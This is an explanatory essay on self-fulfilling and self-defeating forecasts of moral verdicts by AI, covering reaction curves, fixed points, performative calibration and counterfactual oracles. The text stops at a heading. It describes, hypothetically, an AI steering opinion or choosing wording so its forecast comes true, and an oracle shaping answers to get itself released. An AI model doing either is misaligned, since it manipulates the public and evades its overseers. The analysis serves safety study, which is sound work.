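# Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts when an AI predicts moral verdicts

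## Forecasts that change the judgment they predict

A forecast about people can change what they do, and so whether it comes true. An election poll may draw voters to the leading candidate, and a report that a road is clear may fill it with cars. Forecasts can affect moral judgments in the same way. If people hear that most of their neighbours will soon accept a new practice, a few may accept it for that reason, and a few may turn against it. AI makes this effect more important because a single system may invent a practice, predict how people will judge it, and then use the prediction. Sociologists, philosophers, economists and machine-learning researchers have studied predictions of this kind, and their work supports several different answers to whether such a forecast can be neutral.

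Suppose an AI system designs a grief treatment that shortens the worst of mourning after a death in the family from a year to three weeks. The system also predicts that in five years, 70% of the country's adults will call the treatment acceptable. That share is the predicted verdict. A verdict is the judgment a stated group reaches on an option at a stated time, measured as the proportion who call it acceptable.

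The forecast can alter the verdict in three ways, the most obvious of which is publication. When a newspaper prints the 70% figure, some readers who had no settled opinion take it as a sign that decent people see nothing wrong with the treatment. Others resent being told what they are going to think and decide the opposite.

The AI can also act on the forecast without disclosing it. Because the forecast is 70%, it recommends that hospitals train staff and stock the drug, and five years later most adults know somebody who took it and seems fine. If the forecast had been 20%, the AI might have dropped the treatment after a small trial, and the few people who remembered it would probably still find the idea unsettling.

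The AI may also write the description that people judge. "Relief from disabling grief" and "a drug that stops you missing your husband" might both fit the same pills. An AI that tries out many descriptions can pick the one that brings approval closest to the 70% it forecast. Its forecast will then look accurate even if it had badly misjudged public opinion beforehand.

AI systems already predict moral judgments on a smaller scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Delphi, a model that Jiang and colleagues trained on 1.75 million human moral judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States. It also reports on a comparison of language models with the Moral Machine, a very large survey of how people want self-driving cars to settle dilemmas. The larger models closely match the average human preference, but they express it almost absolutely even where people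 are divided. A system with that fault might forecast 95% agreement where 65% was right. People's verdicts would reveal the error if they hadn't heard the forecast, but if they heard it and moved toward it, the error would look smaller than it was.

### Prophecy, from Merton to machine learning

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) told a parable about a solvent, well-run bank in 1932 that fails within days because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. By his definition, the prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation" and produces the behaviour that makes it true. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. Merton worried that the prophet can afterwards point to the ruined bank as proof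 of having been right from the start. He discussed the opposite case only in a footnote, where he called a prediction that fails because it changes behaviour a "suicidal prophecy".

The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, used the broader term "Oedipus effect" for any influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. He named it after the oracle whose prophecy led to the killing of Oedipus's father. In a footnote about psychoanalysis, he used the term to ask how far an analyst's expectations shape the patient's responses, which the analyst then counts as evidence. This example is closer to the grief treatment than the bank example is, because the analyst, like the AI, is predicting what people will say.

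Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts are both now called reflexive predictions, meaning predictions that affect the outcomes they are about. A self-fulfilling forecast helps bring about what it predicts, and a self-defeating forecast helps prevent it. Neither has to determine the outcome alone. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, proposed that a prediction is reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the event. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Without a public prediction, Smith wins with a probability above 99.9%. If an analyst predicts on television that Jones will win, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones, who then wins with a probability above 99.9%. A small chance of the other result remains either way, so a definition that required the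 broadcast to guarantee a different winner would exclude this case. The definition should also allow for partial effects when verdicts are percentages. A forecast of 70% approval that raises approval from 60% to 65% has moved the verdict closer to the prediction but is still wrong by five points.

Kopec also worked out how reflexivity changes the strength of evidence. Three voters choose between X and Y by tossing coins, and an analyst who supposes that voter A will choose X predicts that X will win. If the voters don't hear the prediction, a win for X is three times as likely when the supposition is true as when it is false. If a loudspeaker announces the prediction and voter B follows it, the win is only twice as likely, so it is weaker evidence for the supposition. If the voters react in other ways, the same win can be stronger evidence for the supposition, or even evidence against it.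 So a run of correct forecasts about the grief treatment would not by itself show that the AI understood what people value.

Economists recognized the problem before Merton did. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with enough authority would invalidate itself, because the public would act on it (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecasts can still come true after they are published.

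Machine learning came to the subject much later. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, began from a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. Their word for such predictions was "performative", which Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace to the philosophy of language: to say "I promise" is to perform an act, where most sentences describe something. Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, then D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results once somebody puts that model to use,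 and the quantity to keep small is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

This is the average error ℓ on cases Z that the model itself has helped to produce. Because θ appears twice, there are two ways to reduce the error, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning fits the model to people as they are, while steering changes people so that the model's predictions become more accurate. An AI can make its 70% forecast correct by understanding what adults think about grief, or by changing what they think until the figure is 70%.

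The grief forecast differs from most of what this literature covers. A bank's model makes a separate prediction for each borrower, and together those predictions change the population. The AI's 70% is one public figure about everybody, which is closer to the forecasts Morgenstern worried about. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) makes the more basic complaint that researchers have treated a permanent condition of all applied machine learning as a technical problem. It recommends continuous work by institutions instead of a search for an equilibrium.

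### How a prediction gets to its target

The philosophers King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, break the process into three steps: someone treats the prediction as credible, someone uses it, and the system it describes is sensitive to that use. Their recurring example is the Oak School experiment of 1968, in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave teachers the names of pupils whom a test had supposedly identified as about to make rapid intellectual progress. The researchers had actually picked the names, about a fifth of the children, at random. Eight months later those children had gained more IQ points than their classmates. The result depended on the teachers believing the list. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, suspects that teachers in later replications, who could have read about the original experiment in the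 press, grew wary of psychologists who gave them such lists.

A prediction can be credible for reasons other than evidence. King and Mertens list several reasons why people rely on one, including the predictor's reputation, the influence of what others are doing, wishful thinking, and the need to make a decision when no other prediction is available. They also count many things as using a prediction, such as publishing it, sending police to a street because of it, or forming an expectation without doing anything further.

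Given these steps, the three routes from the grief forecast to the verdict seem rather unequal. A published figure has to convince many readers, any of whom can ignore it. When the AI acts on its own forecast or words the treatment to suit it, only the AI has to rely on the forecast. Public scepticism about AI predictions would therefore weaken the effect of publication but do little about the other two routes.

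A prediction that passes through all the steps is reflexive, but it is self-fulfilling only if the predicted outcome then occurs because of how somebody used the prediction. Scholars disagree somewhat about how strictly to interpret "because". Suppose 70% of adults would have accepted the treatment anyway, after a slow public debate, but the forecast cut the debate short and they accepted it on the forecast's authority. King and Mertens would still call the forecast self-fulfilling, since it led people to accept the treatment. Kopec would not, since the outcome would have occurred anyway, and Biggs likewise asks whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. The stricter test is easier to apply to a percentage, because it only involves comparing two numbers, but it doesn't detect people who reached the same answer without thinking it through.

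King and Mertens also distinguish two kinds of sensitivity. Suppose a teacher expects a pupil to succeed. She may set the pupil harder exercises, so that the pupil learns more and writes a better exam. This is substantive sensitivity, because the thing the prediction is about has changed. Or she may teach exactly as before and mark the exam more generously, so that only the assessment changes, which they call interpretive sensitivity. The scope for interpretive sensitivity depends on how the forecaster phrases the prediction. Whoever decides what success is has a good deal of discretion in judging "this pupil will succeed", but almost none in judging "this pupil will get at least forty of fifty multiple-choice questions right".

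A moral verdict is at the opposite extreme from the multiple-choice test. There is no answer key, and calling the grief treatment acceptable is itself an assessment of it. A favourable forecast may change the treatment itself, if it brings in money that makes the treatment safer. But the forecast can also change the verdict when the treatment stays the same. People who expect general acceptance may judge by a more lenient standard, and come to see a short mourning as recovery where they would once have seen it as disloyalty to the dead.

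Biggs would not count the generous marker's case as a self-fulfilling prophecy. On his account the pupil must really become able, and a teacher who wrongly sees ability shows only confirmation bias. This distinction is hard to maintain for verdicts. If adults judge the treatment more leniently because of the forecast, the share who call it acceptable has really risen, and nobody has misperceived anything. His exclusion still applies if a pollster who expects 70% approval counts every "it depends" as approval, because the recorded share would then rise although no one's judgment had changed.

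### Reaction curves and three invented populations

If the announced forecast is p, a share between 0 and 1, the reaction curve g(p) gives the share of people who approve after hearing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this a response function. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after being announced, that is, if g(p) = p.

The no-forecast baseline is the verdict people would reach if nobody announced or used a forecast. It differs from g(0), which is the result of announcing that no one will approve. Keeping a forecast secret is not enough to preserve the baseline. Grunberg and Modigliani contrasted public predictions with private ones, which have no causal power, but an AI that hides its forecast from the public and then stocks hospitals based on it has still moved the verdict away from the baseline. The curve g does not include that effect, or the effect of a change in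 wording. To capture those, the AI would need a separate forecast for each action and each description it might choose.

Three invented populations show how much can depend on the shape of the curve.

In Case A, people react weakly to the forecast. Baseline approval is 60%, and g(p) = 0.50 + 0.20p. A forecast that nobody will approve produces 50% approval, and a forecast that everybody will approve produces 70%, so no forecast can move approval more than ten points from the baseline.

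In Case B the reaction is strong, and strongest in the middle. The baseline is 45%. The curve has three pieces:

- g(p) = 0.15 + 0.25p for forecasts up to 0.4
- g(p) = 0.25 + 2.5(p − 0.4) for forecasts from 0.4 to 0.6
- g(p) = 0.60 + 0.25p for forecasts above 0.6

In a hypothetical population where many people wait to see which side is winning, a forecast of 40% approval might lead to 25% approval, and a forecast of 60% might lead to 75%. Between those forecasts, each extra percentage point in the forecast would raise actual approval by two and a half points.

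In Case C, 60% of people approve if the forecast is below 50%, and 40% approve if it is 50% or more. These people resist whichever side the AI says will prevail, and approval drops abruptly when the forecast reaches 50%. The case does not specify a baseline.

Real populations may not resemble any of these, but experiments on opinion give some idea of how steep a real curve is likely to be.

### What "neutral" could mean

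People who ask whether a forecast is neutral may be asking whether it has any influence. A forecast in a sealed envelope has none, provided that nobody, including the AI, acts on it before the five years are up. They may instead be asking whether it favours an outcome. A published figure might start an argument in which thousands of people change their minds in each direction, leaving the national share where it would have been anyway. That forecast would have influenced many people without favouring either side. Or they may be asking whether the forecaster has any choice about what to forecast, unlike a statistics office that must publish whatever number a fixed formula yields.

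A forecast can pass one of these tests and fail another badly. Suppose the office's formula yields 60% for the population in Case B. Approval is then 75%, thirty points above the baseline, although no official chose to influence anyone. An AI that is free to pick its figure, on the other hand, might happen to pick one that changes nobody's mind. Which test matters depends on what one is worried about. Someone who fears manipulation will care whether the forecaster was free to choose the figure, but someone who wants a population to make up its own mind about grief has reason to object to the thirty-point rise whatever its cause.

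These differences lead to five views. The first is that a public forecast can be neutral if it is self-consistent. Perdomo (2025) gives this some support in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showing that accurate prediction is always achievable however predictions influence events, though he finds it often undesirable. The second is that the AI should predict what people would decide if nobody saw the prediction. The third is that a forecast will influence people, which is acceptable as long as the AI has no say in which way. The fourth is that a single number leaves people too little to decide, so the AI should report a range of possible verdicts or a separate forecast for each course of action. The fifth is that no forecast in use is neutral and that whoever uses one must justify its influence. The philosopher Carissa Véliz takes a similar view in unSILOed's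 *Episode 657*, where she argues that forecasts are speech acts that intervene in the world and that people should be able to contest the criteria behind them.

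## The view that a public forecast can stay correct after everyone hears it

Morgenstern objected to public economic forecasts because the forecaster can never catch up with the people who react to them. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) retells a standard example in which an agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Growers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never comes. The economist could allow for their reaction and publish a higher price, but growers would react to that figure too, and so on without end. Morgenstern's own example, in his 1928 thesis, was Sherlock Holmes escaping from Moriarty by train. Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to Dover and will try to catch him there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, in which case Holmes should stay on the train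 to Dover.

The regress arises because each new figure needs correcting. In their 1954 replies, Grunberg and Modigliani and Herbert Simon therefore asked whether there is a figure that needs no correction. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) discussed the price of a commodity whose suppliers base their expectations partly on a published forecast. Simon discussed elections, in which some voters join the side that the polls favour and others rally to the underdog. His case is closer to a moral verdict, since a vote share and an approval share are both percentages of a population.

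Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that a forecaster who told nobody could predict the price correctly. Harel quotes their reason for thinking that this ability helps with public forecasts too. To predict privately, the forecaster must know how people form expectations from information and how they act on those expectations. A published forecast is one more piece of information, so the forecaster can also work out how people will react to it. On this argument, an AI that fully understood how adults would come to judge the grief treatment would also know the reaction curve g.

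In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that how people react to a forecast depends on how much they believe the forecaster. Each level of public trust has its own correct forecast, and a correct forecast may exist without any forecaster ever finding it.

### Why a curve without jumps must cross the diagonal

The reaction curve shows how the share of people who approve depends on the forecast they hear. On a square graph, the forecast runs along the bottom from 0% to 100%, and the share who approve runs up the side on the same scale. Approval equals the forecast along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so a forecast is self-consistent where the curve meets the diagonal.

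At the left edge, where the AI has announced that nobody will approve, the curve starts on or above the diagonal because approval cannot be lower than 0%. At the right edge, where the AI has announced that everybody will approve, the curve ends on or below the diagonal because approval cannot exceed 100%. If the curve has no jumps, it must therefore touch the diagonal at least once.

Let h(p) = g(p) − p, the amount by which approval exceeds the forecast. Then h(0) = g(0) ≥ 0, and h(1) = g(1) − 1 ≤ 0. If g is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, then h is too, so by the intermediate value theorem h(p) = 0 for at least one p.

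This is the simplest case of a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which both 1954 papers used. Brouwer's theorem also covers several forecasts published together, such as one for each region of a country. Apart from continuity, the argument requires only that approval has a lowest and a highest possible value, so it works however strongly people react. Grunberg and Modigliani thought the social world normally meets these conditions, and concluded that the main difficulty in predicting it is getting the private prediction right.

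### Solving the three cases

In Case A, a self-consistent forecast must satisfy p = 0.50 + 0.20p, which gives p = 0.625. If the AI announces 62.5%, then 62.5% approve, compared with 60% if there had been no forecast. The forecast is correct even though hearing it changed some people's minds. If people reacted half as strongly, so that g(p) = 0.55 + 0.10p, the self-consistent forecast would be about 61.1%.

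Case B has three self-consistent forecasts, one on each piece of the curve:

- 0.15 + 0.25p = p gives p = 0.20
- 0.25 + 2.5(p − 0.4) = p gives p = 0.50
- 0.60 + 0.25p = p gives p = 0.80

The same population would reject the same treatment by four to one after a forecast of 20% and accept it by four to one after a forecast of 80%.

In Case C, no public forecast stays correct, because approval drops from 60% to 40% in a single jump and the curve skips over the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. The best single forecast is 50%, which is wrong by ten points.

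A continuous curve crosses the diagonal only once if its slope is below 1 everywhere. Approval then rises by less than one point when the forecast rises by one point, so h(p) always falls as p increases and cannot be zero twice. Case A meets this condition with a slope of 0.2, but Case B does not, because its slope is 2.5 between 40% and 60%. Negative slopes are all below 1, so if a population reacts against forecasts and its approval changes without jumps, there is exactly one self-consistent figure.

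Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 theorem concerns whether a correct figure exists, and a forecaster who knows the curve can solve for that figure and publish only once. The philosopher Roger Buck read the theorem roughly as describing trial and error, in which a forecaster publishes a forecast, sees how many people approve, and publishes that share as the next forecast. He argued that correct public prediction is possible if the series of corrected forecasts settles on one figure. In their reply, *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this "an admittedly tempting mistake".

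The cases show how the two procedures differ. Repeated correction works well in Case A, where each round cuts the remaining error to a fifth. In Case C, the forecast alternates between 60% and 40% forever. In Case B, an AI that starts by announcing the 45% baseline sees 37.5% approve. It then announces 37.5% and about 24% approve, then about 21%, and the series falls to 20%. If it had started at 51%, approval would have risen to 52.5%, then to about 56%, 66% and 76%, and eventually to 80%. Overestimating the baseline by six points would therefore turn rejection into acceptance. The series never reaches 50% unless it starts there, because each round in the middle of the curve multiplies the distance from 50% by two and a half.

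Palacio-Vera traces such differences to the kinds of people in the population. In his model, a very large number of people each make a yes-or-no choice and revise their expectations when these are wrong. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. If a significant proportion are hermits, the population settles into one stable outcome, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people will believe it. If everyone is a tracker, a public forecast that people fully believe can be correct even when no correct private forecast was possible, so the forecaster mainly needs to be credible. Case B seems to describe a population with many trackers, where an AI could have a perfect record without understanding much about grief.

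### Whole people and round numbers

In 1982, K. E. Aubert objected that Simon's argument relies on Brouwer's theorem, which is about quantities that vary continuously, while a population consists of individuals who each say yes or no. Harel illustrates the objection with a mayoral election in a town of ten voters, where a candidate can win 20% or 30% of the votes but never 25%. A curve that passes smoothly through every percentage therefore does not describe the town. The cosmologist John D. Barrow made the same point in a 1998 letter to a newspaper, writing that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He wanted to explain why Simon's result seemed to contradict general arguments by Popper and by MacKay that predictions of this kind are impossible.

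The objection is mathematically correct, but it often makes little practical difference in a large population. If ten adults behaved as in Case A, approval could be 60% or 70% but nothing in between, so a forecast of 62.5% could not be exactly right. Among 50 million adults, the possible shares are only two millionths of a percentage point apart. If neighbouring forecasts produce nearly the same approval, some forecast will be wrong by less than any survey could detect.

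Much the same is true of the objection, which Harel takes from Øfsti and Østerberg, that people see forecasts only as round numbers. In Case A, announcing 62% produces 62.4% approval, and announcing 63% produces 62.6%. If the newspaper that reports the result also rounds to the nearest whole number, both forecasts come true, whereas without rounding there was only one correct forecast.

Even a large population may have no self-consistent forecast if many people switch at the same figure. Harel cites the sociologist Richard Henshel's observation that shops charge $39.99 because many customers balk at $40, which puts a jump in the demand curve at that price. For approval, the most likely place for a jump is 50%, where a forecast that most people will disapprove turns into a forecast that most will approve. Case C arises, for example, if 40% of adults approve and 40% disapprove whatever the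 forecast, and the remaining 20% turn against the treatment as soon as a majority is expected to favour it. If those 20% had different breaking points, spread evenly between forecasts of 40% and 60%, the curve would slope down gently and cross the diagonal at 50%, so a forecast of 50% would be self-consistent.

Another reply is to forecast probabilities instead of yes or no. *Fixed points and free will* sets out the problem for a single agent who hears a prediction of its own action before acting. If there are two possible actions and the agent always does the opposite of what was predicted, every prediction is false. Suppose instead that the AI tells one woman the probability that she will approve, and her actual chance of approving falls continuously as the announced probability rises. The two numbers must then be equal at some point. If her chance is 1 − p after she hears p, a forecast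 of 50% is correct, though nobody learns much from it.

Continuous quantities do not always guarantee that a correct public forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied the 1954 question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Jordan found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction might not exist unless the forecaster relied on a very narrow class of data.

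### Reactions that break the forecast

Harel argues more generally that self-defeating reactions make some predictions impossible, and sorts the reactions by how they do so. A weak reaction is predictable and comes from people who do not want to prove the forecaster wrong, such as the wheat growers who want a good price. Such a reaction rules out a correct forecast only if the curve jumps over the diagonal, so one has to check each case.

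A strong reaction is unpredictable because somebody does something new. In Harel's example, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in a hundred days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer who believes the prediction invents a technology that does. No forecaster could have written down the reaction curve beforehand without already having the invention. A forecast about the grief treatment might likewise lead someone to devise a new mourning ritual or a new argument, and public opinion might move in a way that no earlier data suggested. Harel accepts that creativity can also upset private predictions, but adds that a public forecast may provoke it. Such creativity seems to me to limit what a forecaster can know, but not which forecasts could come true.

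A vicious reaction is one meant to make the forecast fail. Grunberg and Modigliani compared it to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first. They accepted that correct public prediction is impossible in such a game but thought such cases had little practical importance. Harel disagrees, and describes wheat growers who want the government to raise a controlled price. They grow less than the ministry's economist predicted, at some cost to themselves, so that the economist looks incompetent and the minister intervenes.

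Opponents of an AI that forecasts moral verdicts might well have a similar motive. Harel's proof assumes that they can set the outcome themselves, which no group can do with a national approval share. But if 2% of adults act together, they can choose between two results that are two points apart, so they can make any forecast wrong by at least one point. Whether that matters depends on how precise the forecast had to be.

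### Calibration when the curve has jumps

The 1954 argument fails in Case C because it requires one figure that is right every time. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo requires only that forecasts match outcomes on average over many occasions, and he lets the forecaster pick figures at random. With these changes, he can drop the assumption of continuity.

In Perdomo's setting, a predictor receives some facts x about a case, such as a patient's age and smoking history, and announces a forecast p. The outcome y, a number between 0 and 1, is then drawn from a probability distribution that may depend on x and p in any way. The forecast can change the outcome but not the facts, since predicting heart disease does not change how long a patient has smoked. Earlier work generally assumed that a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in outcomes.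 Perdomo points out that this assumption excludes an ordinary practice in schools, where counsellors give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chances fall below a fixed cutoff, so a small change in the forecast can determine whether a pupil gets help.

The guarantee is a demanding form of calibration called performative multicalibration. For a collection C of tests, the predictor must satisfy

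|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in C

Here y − p is the forecast's error, and the test c sets how much each case counts. If c is always 1, the average outcome must be within ε of the average forecast. If c is 1 for treatments aimed at widowed people and 0 for all others, the averages must agree among those treatments. With more tests, fewer of the forecaster's errors can go undetected.

To show that such a predictor always exists, Perdomo imagines a game against a hostile opponent. In each round the forecaster commits to a rule for making forecasts, and the opponent, who can see what the forecast will be, chooses the outcome. An algorithm called K29, by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, keeps the forecaster's average errors small even against this opponent. Before each round, it adds up its past errors separately for each forecast it could announce, giving more weight to rounds in which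 both the case and the forecast were similar to the ones being considered. It then announces a forecast for which the sum is zero. If there is none, it announces 100% if the weighted sums show that past outcomes were higher than forecast, and 0% if they were lower. After n rounds, the final predictor makes each forecast with a rule chosen at random from the n rules the algorithm used.

The weighted sum is zero at some figure for the same reason that a smooth reaction curve crosses the diagonal. The sum varies continuously with the figure, so it cannot change sign without passing through zero. Here the continuity comes from the weights, which the forecaster chooses, rather than from the public's reactions, which nobody controls. The opponent in this game can do anything that Harel's vicious agents can do and can still make every forecast wrong, but can't keep the errors from averaging out.

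The method also needs no knowledge of the reaction curve, which removes Palacio-Vera's worry about information, but it needs many rounds. The errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many rounds. With one test and 10,000 rounds, Perdomo's formula guarantees, with 95% confidence, an average error of at most about eight percentage points. The grief treatment gets only one verdict, after five years, so an AI could collect enough rounds only by forecasting verdicts on thousands of options. The public would also have to keep reacting in the same way, which people might not do if they noticed that some of the figures were random.

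### What the tests miss

Suppose the AI forecasts verdicts on many treatments, and people react to each forecast as they do in Case C. Half the time it announces 49%, and 60% then approve. The other half it announces 51%, and 40% approve. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 50%, but every forecast is wrong by 11 points. Always announcing 50% would have been slightly better, with an error of 10 points. The higher forecast is also always followed by the lower approval.

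Stricter tests catch this only if they distinguish between the two forecasts. For a test c that depends only on the forecast, the average in Perdomo's condition is 0.055 × (c(0.49) − c(0.51)), which is close to zero if the test treats 49% and 51% almost alike. The AI therefore passes if an auditor groups all forecasts from 45% to 55% together, but an auditor who looks at the 49% forecasts separately will find that 60% approved each time. Perdomo's results for K29 cover any finite collection of tests that are continuous in the forecast. They don't cover the second auditor's test, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a single forecast value. Nobody could satisfy that auditor in Case C, because no forecast is ever followed by the approval it predicts.

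The guarantee is even weaker if the only test is whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. K29 would then announce 100% in Case C, then 0%, then 100% again, and would be wrong by sixty points each time.

Perdomo uses a similar example, with a yes-or-no outcome, to prove that calibrated forecasts can be nearly as bad as possible. For forecasts up to 50%, the true probability of a yes is one percentage point above the forecast, and for higher forecasts it is one point below, so no forecast is exactly right. A predictor that switches evenly between 50% and a very slightly higher figure can still pass every bounded test that is continuous in the forecast, to within any chosen margin. But its forecasts hardly vary and the probability of a yes stays close to 50%, so the forecasts explain none of the variance in the outcomes. The average squared error is about 0.25. If the predictor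 had always announced 0%, a yes would have followed only 1% of the time, and the average squared error would have been 0.01.

Perdomo observes that somebody who saw only the data might conclude that the calibrated predictor has no influence and is "just a great predictor." An AI with well-calibrated moral forecasts could cite its record as proof that it was right, as Merton's prophet cited the bank's ruin, even if its forecasts had helped bring about the verdicts.

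### Stable forecasts, optimal forecasts, and the choice between 20% and 80%

In research on performative prediction, a forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the population it produced. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would score better when each is scored on the population it would itself produce. In the example with the coin tosses, announcing 50% is almost stable, because hardly any other forecast would have scored better on the resulting tosses. But it is far from optimal, because announcing 0% would have made people much more predictable. Perdomo proves that predictors which pass a suitable set of calibration tests are stable, at least for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, and his example shows that they need not be optimal.

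When the forecast is a single number scored by squared error, it is stable exactly when it is self-consistent. If a share g(p) of the population approves, the best forecast for that population is g(p), so p is the best forecast only if it equals g(p). In Case B, the stable forecasts are 20%, 50% and 80%. The 50% forecast counts even though repeatedly correcting a forecast near 50% moves it further away, because "stable" here means only that the forecaster has no reason to change the figure.

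Optimality depends on what the score measures. If it measures how far the announced share is from the actual share, all three self-consistent forecasts are optimal, with no error. If it measures the average squared error in predicting whether each adult will approve, as in Perdomo's yes-or-no setting, the results for Case B are different:

| Announced forecast | Approval afterwards | Error in the share | Average squared error per person |
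|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.25% | 11.25 points | 0.149 |
| 20% | 20% | none | 0.160 |
| 50% | 50% | none | 0.250 |
| 80% | 80% | none | 0.160 |
| 95% | 83.75% | 11.25 points | 0.149 |

The optimal forecasts are now 5% and 95%, although neither comes true. They push people closer to unanimity, which makes each person's verdict easier to predict. A scoring system can therefore reward an AI for a forecast that is wrong about the share.

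Perdomo concludes from the gap between stability and optimality that a good predictor should steer outcomes as well as match them. This is sensible for heart disease, where nearly everyone agrees which outcome is better. He also mentions that a score can reward a particular outcome directly. For the grief treatment, that would mean scoring the AI on how many people approve of it, and whoever wrote the score would have decided the moral question for everyone.

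Without such a score, accuracy doesn't determine which forecast to announce in Case B, because 20% and 80% tie on both measures in the table. They differ only in whether a large majority of the country ends up condemning the treatment or accepting it, which people were supposed to decide for themselves. Repeated correction starting from the baseline would lead to 20%, but only because the baseline happens to be below 50%. The AI could report all three figures instead, although people might then react to the list.

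It could also announce 50%, because that is the self-consistent figure closest to the 45% who would have approved without a forecast. The purpose of that choice is to stay close to the verdict people would reach on their own, so the forecaster might do better to predict that verdict directly.

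## The view that the AI should predict the verdict with the forecast's effect removed

An AI that publishes its forecasts and checks them against what happens will not learn to predict the no-forecast baseline. Only self-consistent forecasts earn a perfect score, and in Cases A and B none of them equals the baseline.

Researchers have suggested two remedies. A counterfactual forecast predicts what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, and an AI can learn to make one if its trainers score only the forecasts that nobody saw. A conditional forecast gives a separate prediction for each action people might take in response, so their choice of action no longer makes the prediction wrong.

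### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, considered a more dramatic danger than a skewed opinion poll, which is that an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, might use its answer to get itself released. They assumed that the oracle was arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. Such an oracle would give that answer whatever the question was. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer removes this motive, but also any reason to answer well.

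Their design, the counterfactual oracle, erases a few answers at random and rewards the AI only for those. For the grief treatment, training would go as follows:

1. Someone asks what share of adults will approve of the treatment in five years, and the AI records an answer.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure can be small.
3. If the device spares the answer, the AI shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote.
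4. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits five years, looks up the share who approve, and rewards the AI according to how close the answer came.

The AI receives no reward for answers that people read, so it has no incentive to shape them. Its only incentive to make them accurate is that it must answer before it can tell whether people will read the answer.

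Let F be the share who approve and o the AI's answer. If the reward for an erased answer is −(F − o)² and the reward for any other answer is zero, the expected reward is

−q[v + (m − o)²]

Here q is the chance of erasure, m is the average verdict when nobody has read the answer, and v is the variance of that verdict. Since nobody reads an erased answer, m and v do not depend on o, and the AI does best by answering m. As a proper scoring rule, squared error rewards honesty only if the forecast does not affect the outcome, and erasure guarantees this.

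The best answer in Case B is therefore 45%, and the AI doesn't have to choose between 20% and 80%. Even Case C has a correct counterfactual forecast, whatever its baseline, because people can't rebel against a prediction they haven't heard.

The chance of erasure affects how fast the AI learns, but not which answer is best. Suppose the AI forecasts verdicts on a thousand treatments a year and the device erases one answer in a hundred. The AI then learns from about ten cases a year, each with a five-year delay.

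Armstrong and O'Rourke attach conditions to the questions. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, doctors must still test the treatment when an erasure occurs, or the automatic system has nothing to measure. Hospitals would also have to offer the grief treatment without a forecast. And no one may respond to an erasure by asking a second AI the same question, because if the public reads the second AI's forecast, the first AI learns to predict the verdict of people who have read one.

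### Why the motive disappears and the influence does not

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain the design with a kind of graph. Arrows run from causes to effects, and the graph marks one variable as the AI's decision and another as its reward. If a path runs from the decision through some part of the world to the reward, the AI may gain by changing that part of the world. Their example is a system that predicts share prices and earns its reward from the prices that follow:

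answer → price → reward

If such a system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and investors trust it, the company may go bankrupt as a result, and the system then gets full reward.

For the counterfactual oracle the graph contains two copies of the world, which share the same background facts. People read the answer in the actual world and not in the other:

- answer → actual verdict
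- answer → reward ← verdict if nobody had read the answer

The causal diagram has no arrow from the actual verdict to the reward, so the AI gains nothing by changing what people think. Trainers cannot observe both the world where people read the answer and the world where they don't, so in practice they erase some answers at random before anyone reads them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the AI as alternating between two modes. When people read the answer, the AI could influence them, but its reward is fixed at zero. When the answer is erased, the reward depends on the verdict, so the AI has a motive to influence people but no way to do so.

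The design removes the AI's motive to influence people, but its answer can still affect the actual verdict. Once published, the answer influences people as much as the same figure from any other source would.

### An experiment with 26 companies

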